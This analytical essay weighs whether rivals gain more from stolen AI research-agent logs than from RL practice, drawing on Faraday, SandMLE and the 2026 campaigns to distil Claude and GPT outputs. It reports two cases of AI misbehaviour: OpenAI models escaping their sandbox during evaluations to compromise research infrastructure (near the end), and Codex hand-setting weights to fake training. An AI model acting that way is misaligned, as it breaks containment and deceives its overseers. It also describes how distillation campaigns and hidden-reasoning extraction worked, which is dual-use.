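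A company that sells access to a model can send customers rewritten reasoning and keep the original. A laboratory's internal logs have to contain the original reasoning because the people and programs that read them need it, so a thief who gets into the logs gets it too.

The agent is the first of those readers. It works from its earlier reasoning throughout a run, so the laboratory can't replace that reasoning mid-run without risking worse research. The rewriting would have to wait until after the run, when Anthropic's automated reviewers go through agents' activity. If the rewriter had put every conclusion before its evidence, a reviewer could no longer tell whether an agent had reached the conclusion from the results or settled on it first. David Africa suspected that the agent in the Personas project made its choices after seeing the results, and the order of events in a log is the best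 way to check a suspicion like that.

O'Shei makes a similar complaint on behalf of customers, who pay for the reasoning and often first learn from it that an agent is going wrong. The complaint is stronger inside a laboratory, where agents can change the company's own code and use its largest machines.

A laboratory that wants to train its next model on its agents' runs has another reason not to rewrite them. Changes that make the text poor training data for a rival's model would also make it poor training data for the laboratory's own.

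The laboratory could give most of its staff rewritten logs and keep the originals in a smaller, better guarded store. A thief who reached only the rewritten copies would get less. But the protection would come mainly from the guarded store, and the laboratory could get most of it without rewriting anything, by storing the reasoning apart from the commands and results. Deleting old reasoning would protect more, but it would then be unavailable for any later investigation or training that needed it. Either way, a thief could still steal the commands and results, and OpenAI's comparison suggests that a rival able to add RL could do quite well with those and a summary.

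## Faraday: a research agent trained by reinforcement learning

If practice can make up for missing reasoning, a rival may not need stolen logs. The closest test of this is a research agent called Faraday. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) describe using RL to train it to reproduce results from published papers. They list five training stages, all RL, and report no SFT on another model's runs.

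Falck and colleagues note that nobody recorded the work behind the papers they used, so no model can have trained on it. Faraday had to work out on its own how to get from the method to the result, which a log of that work would have shown.

### Reproducing missing figures

Falck and colleagues built a set of 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers. For each task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro located a figure that reports results, and software removed it from the paper. The agent gets the rest of the paper and the figure's caption, and must run experiments that reproduce the figure. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200 chip. Many of the original experiments exceed these limits, so the agent often has to decide how to shrink one while preserving what it was meant to show. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply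 AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, an open Alibaba model with 27 billion weights. It plans the experiments and interprets the results, but its instructions forbid it to write code. It hands that work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reads a transcript of what Codex did.

No simple program can check whether a scaled-down experiment is a fair replication, so language models score it. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the original figure. GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to compare Faraday's figure with the original and read the code, which it can also rerun. It scores five things from 0 to 1: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, effort and honesty. The reward is the average of the five scores.

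### Learning from groups of attempts

Faraday's training method is a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Du and colleagues also tried. In the standard version, attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is its reward. Training then uses the advantage in place of the raw score. Faraday made eight attempts at each task, and Falck and colleagues compared each attempt with the average of the other seven. An attempt that scored 0.7 when the others averaged 0.5 was therefore 0.2 better than expected.

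GPT-5.5 also weighted each turn in a run by its estimated importance. Suppose the run above had two turns of equal length, with a weight of 1.5 for the one with the key decision and 0.5 for the other. Their advantages would be 0.3 and 0.1. When Falck and colleagues removed these weights late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 steps. Du and colleagues' version, which didn't help MLExpert, also gave every step of a run equal credit.

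Each training step used 80 attempts, so the 659 steps took about 53,000 attempts, or about 220 per task. Attempts were limited to 30 minutes for the first 382 steps and an hour after that. If every attempt used its full time, the experiments took about 5,300 hours on an H200, close to the upper estimate for the contest runs that MLExpert learned from. At $3 an hour, that is about $16,000, not counting the chips that ran and trained Faraday itself or the fees for Codex and the judge.

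### Faraday against Claude and GPT-5.5

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent attempted every task eight times, and the same judge scored the runs. Faraday had the highest average score on 60 per cent of the test tasks, compared with about a third if the agents were equally good. Its overall score on the test tasks was 6 per cent higher than Claude's and 8 per cent higher than GPT-5.5's. It beat both on 73 per cent of the training tasks, but it had been trained on those.

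The improvement came from RL, not just from having Codex as a tool. Before RL, the same Qwen model with Codex was the weakest agent in the comparison.

A more serious doubt is that Faraday was trained throughout to score well with this judge, and the other agents weren't. Falck and colleagues partly addressed this by having Claude Opus 4.8 use the judge's feedback to rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds. This made little difference to GPT-5.5's scores, so telling it what the judge rewards was evidently not enough. But RL could still have taught Faraday to exploit quirks of the judge that are hard to put into instructions.

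The judge's agreement with people is therefore important. Nineteen people who had started or finished a doctorate ranked runs on ten tasks. Falck and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure agreement, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The last column converts τ into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
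|---|---|---|
| The judge and itself, on a second scoring | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| A simpler judge without rubrics, and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The judge agrees with people only slightly more often than chance, but people don't agree with each other much more often. Falck and colleagues picked tasks on which the two judges disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. The judge is much more consistent than it is accurate by human standards. That consistency makes training stable, but any bias in the judge pushes Faraday in the same direction every time.

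In a second study, people who didn't know which agent had produced which run ranked Faraday's above both others in 29 of 41 comparisons, compared with about 14 expected by chance. But the study included only cases where the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 ahead. It therefore confirms the judge's clearest verdicts but, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

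Some runs suggest that Faraday learned research habits as well as presentation. In one task, a network failed to train, and Codex began setting the network's weights by hand to give the right output. Faraday stopped it and found training settings that worked. In another, Faraday repeated the training five times at each dataset size and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 run trained once per size. The agent in the invented run never checked how much its results varied between repeats. These examples come from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so they don't show how it usually behaves.

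Replica tests only some of the skills a research agent needs. The question and the method come from the paper, which usually also states what the researchers found. Falck and colleagues tried to go further by having Claude write 20 variations with a different dataset or a different claim, and the judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. However, they never checked the judge against human judgments on such tasks, and the agent is still given the question.

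### The commercial models behind Faraday

Faraday depended on stronger models throughout, though it didn't copy their runs. Besides the models that built and scored its tasks, it used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to write its code in the earlier stages and GPT-5.5 later. In the last quarter of training, GPT-5.5 also scored each attempt three times, giving about 80,000 verdicts in all. Some of GPT-5.5's judgement must have passed into Faraday through those scores, even though Faraday was never trained to reproduce GPT-5.5's text.

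The coding tool seems to matter a lot. Falck and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write its own code. It scored lower than Faraday after the same number of steps, even with twice the time per task, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps. This was a single run, so better settings might have prevented the collapse.

The independent route replaces stolen logs with services that any customer can buy. A rival that lost access to those services would need open models to write the code and judge the results. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-32B was a usable substitute for GPT-5 as a teacher, but Falck and colleagues didn't test an open model for writing the code or judging the results.

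### A small model that practised on the test

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, needed much less help from other models. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with only 3 billion weights, on 12 Kaggle contests from *MLE-bench*. The model wrote each program in one go, and half the time it was given an earlier program to improve. An untrained copy of the same model added print statements to each program, so that a program that crashed after loading its data got a slightly higher reward than one that crashed immediately.

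Yang and colleagues compared the student with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that worked on each contest for 24 hours in a harness called AIDE. In their table, the student did better on nine of the 12 contests, including one where Claude never produced a valid answer. The average advantage was 22 per cent. With two other large models included, the student had the best score on seven contests in the table, although the paper's text gives the number as eight.

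The student had a large advantage. It was rewarded for each working program with that program's score on the contest's test data, and its reported result is the best of 128 programs, chosen by the same score. Claude never saw its own test scores. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the student for each contest, which took one to three days on eight A100 chips, and chose only contests where the untrained model could already produce a valid program. The result shows that a small model can find good solutions to a particular problem through long practice, but not that it learned a skill it could use on other problems. Yang and colleagues leave that question for future work.

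They also found that practice tends to favour quick experiments. In a training period of length T, the number of results from one type of program is roughly

n = π × T ÷ Δt

where π is the probability that the student writes that type of program and Δt is the time it takes to run. If the student is equally likely to write a one-minute program and a ten-minute one, training gets ten times as many results from the faster one. On the free-pizza contest, the student settled on a simple model that ran in under a second, although slower ones did better.

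Yang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by Δt. The student then tried slower, better methods, but its running times still tended to fall. A stolen log doesn't have this bias, because it includes whatever slow experiments the laboratory thought worth running.

### Making experiments faster

Slow experiments are also the main reason RL training takes so long. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* reports that running an agent's code on 60 contests from *MLE-bench* took 196 seconds on average. An attempt with 20 such runs would take more than an hour, and RL needs thousands of attempts.

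The paper's solution is SandMLE, a system from Meta that generates small contests. Language models reduce a real contest to its basic structure, move it to a new setting and write a program that generates noisy data from a hidden rule. For example, SandMLE turned a contest on identifying animals in photographs into one on classifying road damage in 147 blurred, computer-generated images. From 60 real contests, which averaged about 4 million data samples each, SandMLE produced 848 training tasks with 50 to 200 samples each. The average running time fell to 14 seconds, so 20 runs take less than five minutes.

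The SandMLE paper also contains the closest available comparison between copying and practice. One version of each Qwen3 student imitated 60 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one practised on the small contests, and one did both. The table gives the number of medals on the 22 contests of MLE-Bench Lite, with valid submissions in brackets, calculated from the published percentages.

| Student | Untrained | SFT on 60 runs | RL only | SFT, then RL |
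|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3 (15) | 3 (16) | 5 (14) | 5 (20) |
| 14B | 4 (16) | 4 (16) | 5 (17) | 6 (21) |
| 30B | 3 (15) | 5 (17) | 6 (22) | 6 (20) |

Models trained with RL won more medals than those trained with SFT at every size, but only by one or two. The paper's largest reported improvement over SFT, 66.9 per cent, is an increase from three medals to five. SFT before RL clearly helped the two smaller students produce valid submissions. The largest student did as well without it, which suggests that a rival with a strong model needs demonstrations less.

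Copying also did worse in an unfamiliar harness. On MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 other Kaggle tasks, the untrained 30B model made valid submissions 71 per cent of the time with a harness called MLE-Agent. The rate fell to 18 per cent after SFT and rose to 84 per cent after RL alone. The 14B model showed the same pattern.

However, sixty runs is a small set, and the RL students had 848 tasks to practise on. MLExpert, with 636 much longer runs, gained more medals from copying than from practice. SandMLE's comparison therefore shows that practice can beat copying from a small set of logs, but it is weak evidence about copying from a laboratory's whole store.

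Reinforcement learning (RL) also depends on rewards for partial success. SandMLE's normal rewards rise in steps, from a valid submission up to a gold medal. When its developers rewarded student models almost entirely for reaching the gold-medal level, the students won three, four and three medals, the same as before training. Training a student to imitate logs first could supply some of the early successes that RL needs.

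### When practice could replace stolen logs

Stealing logs of short experiments that a model or program can score would probably save a rival some computing power and some months of engineering, but give it little that it couldn't have produced itself. Faraday learned from public papers, and SandMLE generated hundreds of tasks from 60 contests. Falck and colleagues estimate that three major machine-learning conferences alone could supply 36,000 replication tasks a year.

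The largest experiments would require far more compute. Suppose an experiment uses 256 chips for two days, or about 12,300 chip-hours. Running it as many times as Faraday attempted its tasks would occupy 100,000 chips for about nine months. Even a hundredth as many attempts would cost around $19 million at $3 per chip-hour, while a thief would pay only for training on the logs.

A rival without logs could practise on small experiments and hope the skill carries over to large ones. Falck and colleagues tested a modest version of this on eight figures, allowing up to eight hours and eight B300 chips for each. With one attempt per figure, Faraday scored higher than Claude on average and on five of the eight. If the two agents were equally good, a result at least this favourable to Faraday would occur about a third of the time. Eight chips for eight hours is also a tiny amount of compute by a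 large laboratory's standards.

A student model also can't learn from small experiments what appears only at scale. A method that needs a lot of data will look poor on SandMLE's 150 samples, so a student that practises there may learn to avoid it. Records of expensive experiments and their results may therefore be the most valuable part of a stolen store, more so than its examples of how to do research. A large rival would have some such records from its own research, so stolen ones would be most valuable where they covered experiments it hadn't run.

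A direct test would train one of two copies of a model on logs, then give both copies the same amount of computing power for practice. Researchers would repeat this with experiments that take five minutes, several hours and several days. If the copy without logs caught up at every length, that would be good evidence that logs only save time. If it lagged further behind on longer experiments, logs would matter most where practice is slow and expensive.

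It would also help to know whether an agent that had practised only on one-hour tasks could do as well on new week-long projects as one trained on logs of such projects. If it could, even logs of expensive research would be easy to replace.

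## The 2026 campaigns to collect Claude and GPT outputs

A rival that has no stolen logs can still collect the outputs of a laboratory's models by posing as a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI say that Chinese companies did this on a huge scale in 2026. Their accusations show which skills rivals want to copy and how much material they can gather without breaking in.

### Anthropic's February accusation

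On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is one request and Claude's response.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, using and coordinating tools |
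| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. It mainly targeted coding and tool use, which make up most of what a research agent does when it carries out experiments. No company seems to have asked specifically for help choosing experiments or judging their results.

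DeepSeek's campaign was far smaller, but part of it had Claude grade answers against rubrics to provide rewards for RL, which a log can't do. Faraday learned from GPT-5.5's grades in much the same way.

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who ran each campaign. It compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these findings because Anthropic describes the evidence without publishing it.

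Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. DeepSeek-R1's entire SFT dataset had about 6.4 billion. A third of the collected tokens would be 8 to 21 times as large as that dataset, not orders of magnitude larger, as CNAS writes. If exchanges averaged the same number of tokens for each company, DeepSeek collected 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset, while MiniMax collected 120 to 325 billion.

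Even the lower figure for MiniMax is 400 times the size of MLExpert's SFT data on research runs. Much of the MiniMax text may be repeated, since an agent's run usually takes many exchanges and each can include the earlier history. But a shortage of text is unlikely to limit such a campaign.

### Seven companies by September

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are based on those totals and on the assumption that Alibaba and Moonshot were active for all three months.

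| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for those two weeks is about 80 times its whole February figure. However, these figures count all traffic, and only part of it became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from customers of its own Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's responses. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, along with reasoning it had extracted from Claude.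 DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some of its customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Working out which company each request came from must also have been difficult, because the companies shared suppliers. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's two main pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Alibaba's targets included software engineering, long tasks and kernels (the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on a chip). According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the transcripts, including Claude's reasoning, to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, some of MLExpert's and Faraday's ability may come from Claude, since both started from Qwen3.6 models. Faraday would then be weaker evidence that a rival doesn't need another laboratory's outputs.

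Alibaba also used Claude in its own AI research, to build infrastructure for developing models, create RL environments and study model architecture. These sessions could be more useful for copying research skill than most of the 151 million exchanges. Each would leave Alibaba with a log of a strong agent working on Alibaba's own research problems and code, so a student model trained on it wouldn't learn to call another laboratory's private programs. The log would lack Claude's exact reasoning unless Alibaba had extracted that too. Anthropic doesn't say whether Alibaba trained on these sessions, but a rival could get real research logs this way without stealing any.

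Xiaomi's campaign was the smallest of the five. Xiaomi gave Claude conversations and coding sessions that users had held with its own MiMo models, then used Claude's outputs for both SFT and RL. This resembles the remedy for drift that Ross and colleagues proposed, in which the teacher shows what it would have done in the situations the student got into.

Xiaomi also had Claude use the transcripts to reconstruct the developers' working environments, which would be necessary for RL. Anthropic doesn't report how good the reconstructions were. If they worked well, a thief could turn stolen logs into practice tasks, which would make the logs much more valuable.

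### The trade in logs

A company can also buy other people's exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says that unauthorised resellers of access to its models often save their customers' exchanges without telling them, and that some sell the records. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors to train its models. Anthropic was well placed to see this because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs.

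MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, although a reseller might also offer only American models because its customers can't easily get them elsewhere.

Buying users' conversations is harder to prevent than collecting outputs directly because the users were legitimate, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out. The laboratory may see nothing unusual in their requests.

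This trade also widens the range of people who might steal a laboratory's internal logs. A thief with no model or chips could sell the logs to an AI company, since some already buy transcripts and have software to process them. Some research logs may already be on sale, if any of the sold sessions came from users doing AI research. Those logs would cover customers' research, though, and wouldn't include the laboratory's private code or its most expensive experiments.

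### OpenAI's July campaign

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began at a low level in the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

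Moonshot's alleged traffic to Claude was more than 1,400 times as large as those two days of requests. But even a small number of exact traces can be very useful. Li, Cao and colleagues reported large maths gains from just 17,000. The number of traces OpenAI lost is unknown. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and didn't give a success rate or name the models involved.

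OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It doesn't say how many users were in the cluster, and it isn't sure that all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI cites no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". This makes OpenAI's case against Moonshot weaker than that of Anthropic, which describes the kinds of evidence it relied on.

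### The evidence on Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with almost three trillion parameters, on 16 July. It matched or beat the best American models on several benchmarks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. That month the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to the security company Aviatrix. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, Tom's Hardware reported.

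OpenAI recorded its two busiest days more than a week after K3's release, so the requests from those days can't have helped train the released model. Some of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude could have helped, because Anthropic's count starts in May, before the release.

However, Anthropic's report gives little support to the claim about Fable. Its account of Moonshot doesn't mention Fable, and in the ten-day period it describes in detail, most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older line of models. Anthropic says only one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it describes Zhipu as the company trying to distil Fable. The White House may have had other evidence.

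Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk looked for signs of copying in K3, according to The Indian Express. They gave open-weight models 90 questions. When they also supplied the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning, K3 tended to continue in a similar way. On some questions, its text was very close to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

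A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude. Coincidence is therefore a less likely explanation for K3's similarity, since capable models evidently don't all reason in Claude's words. But K3 could have been trained on Claude transcripts that other people had posted online or sold.

The test also can't rule out that a company copied another model. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of having 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in July, yet the DeepSeek model didn't resemble Claude, perhaps because DeepSeek had trained it earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, the South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's early training data. If K2.5 had learned Claude's way of reasoning, the resemblance was lost when Thinking Machines trained Inkling on K2.5's outputs.

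### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on 9 September, saying they had no factual or legal basis and calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters, whose article The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

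Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called distillation "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage, The Indian Express reports. His argument defends the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate, but not the use of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's opponents also complain about fairness, since the company paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of training on pirated books (Fortune, 2026).

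Lambert objects to how the word "distillation" is used in this dispute. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he says that distillation today is better described as training on synthetic (model-generated) data. In a June post on X, Lambert (2026) complains that laboratories use the name of a general technique for the narrower problem of customers tricking their models. In his view, how much the practice helps is a separate debate. According to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), a set of notes on one of his essays, he also thinks the confusion is driving bills in Congress.

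The US government has sided with the laboratories. In memorandum NSTM-4, issued on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to CNAS, the memorandum also previews steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold those responsible to account.

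### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to The Straits Times.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, calls the effect "oversold" and argues that Chinese laboratories wouldn't suffer much without it. It accepts that a frontier model's outputs are an efficient way to get a model to start reasoning. This fits the maths experiments, but companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba already have reasoning models.

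Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and that independent companies would suffer most because big technology companies have valuable data of their own. Yet Alibaba, one of the biggest, ran by far the largest campaign that Anthropic reports. Alibaba may have needed Claude's outputs more than the article suggests, or they may have been so cheap that it collected them without much need.

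CNAS argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. But the effort shows only that the benefit exceeded the cost, and the collectors may have paid far less than the normal price. Anthropic says the resellers use stolen payment cards and credentials.

Strong open-weight models also make it harder to tell how much a student model learned from Claude or GPT. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, says that developers can now use such models as teachers instead of Claude or GPT. MLExpert's main teacher, for example, was the open-weight GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2's developer, Zhipu, is one of the companies Anthropic accuses. A student can therefore learn indirectly from Claude even if its trainers never query Claude themselves.

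Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model with and without the collected data. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' base models nor their data. Some supporters of sanctions acknowledge this difficulty. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed", partly because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a company's existing training. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) also says the benefit is hard to measure from outside.

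Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in the result because it supports US restrictions on chip exports to China. In February it argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This matters to the policy debate because, as *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) explains, DeepSeek's success with fewer computing resources had raised doubts about whether the export restrictions worked.

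### Asking questions and stealing answers

A company that collects outputs can choose its questions. It could describe the collapse in the invented run to Claude a hundred times, with different diagnostics each time, and train its student model to distinguish a bad learning rate from faulty data. It can also focus on whatever the student does badly, ask for grades, and switch to a newer model, as MiniMax did within a day. Someone who steals the run's trajectory gets only one collapse and one diagnosis, and can't ask what the agent would have done if the data had been faulty.

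But the collector, like any customer, has to supply the research problems and run the experiments, and normally sees only a summary of the reasoning. A stolen log already contains the problems, the results and the full reasoning.

The stolen logs might also come from a better teacher model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. If Anthropic's researchers run agents on such models, the logs would be one of the few places where a rival could find examples of those agents' work.

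A rival could combine the two sources by asking the public model follow-up questions about stolen logs, though the laboratory might notice the questions, especially if they mentioned its private code.

None of these accusations involves breaking into a laboratory's internal logs. OpenAI says the people behind the July campaign did not compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI's own models did breach its research systems that month. During cybersecurity evaluations, they got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident shows that such infrastructure can be vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that a rival obtained agent logs.

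Research records can also leak without a break-in. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee of a Chinese technology company asked what seemed to be a DeepSeek model to analyse internal documents, including the full specifications of a flagship AI programme. DeepSeek passed the documents to Claude, almost certainly without the company's knowledge. A laboratory could lose its research logs in the same way if its researchers used another company's agents.
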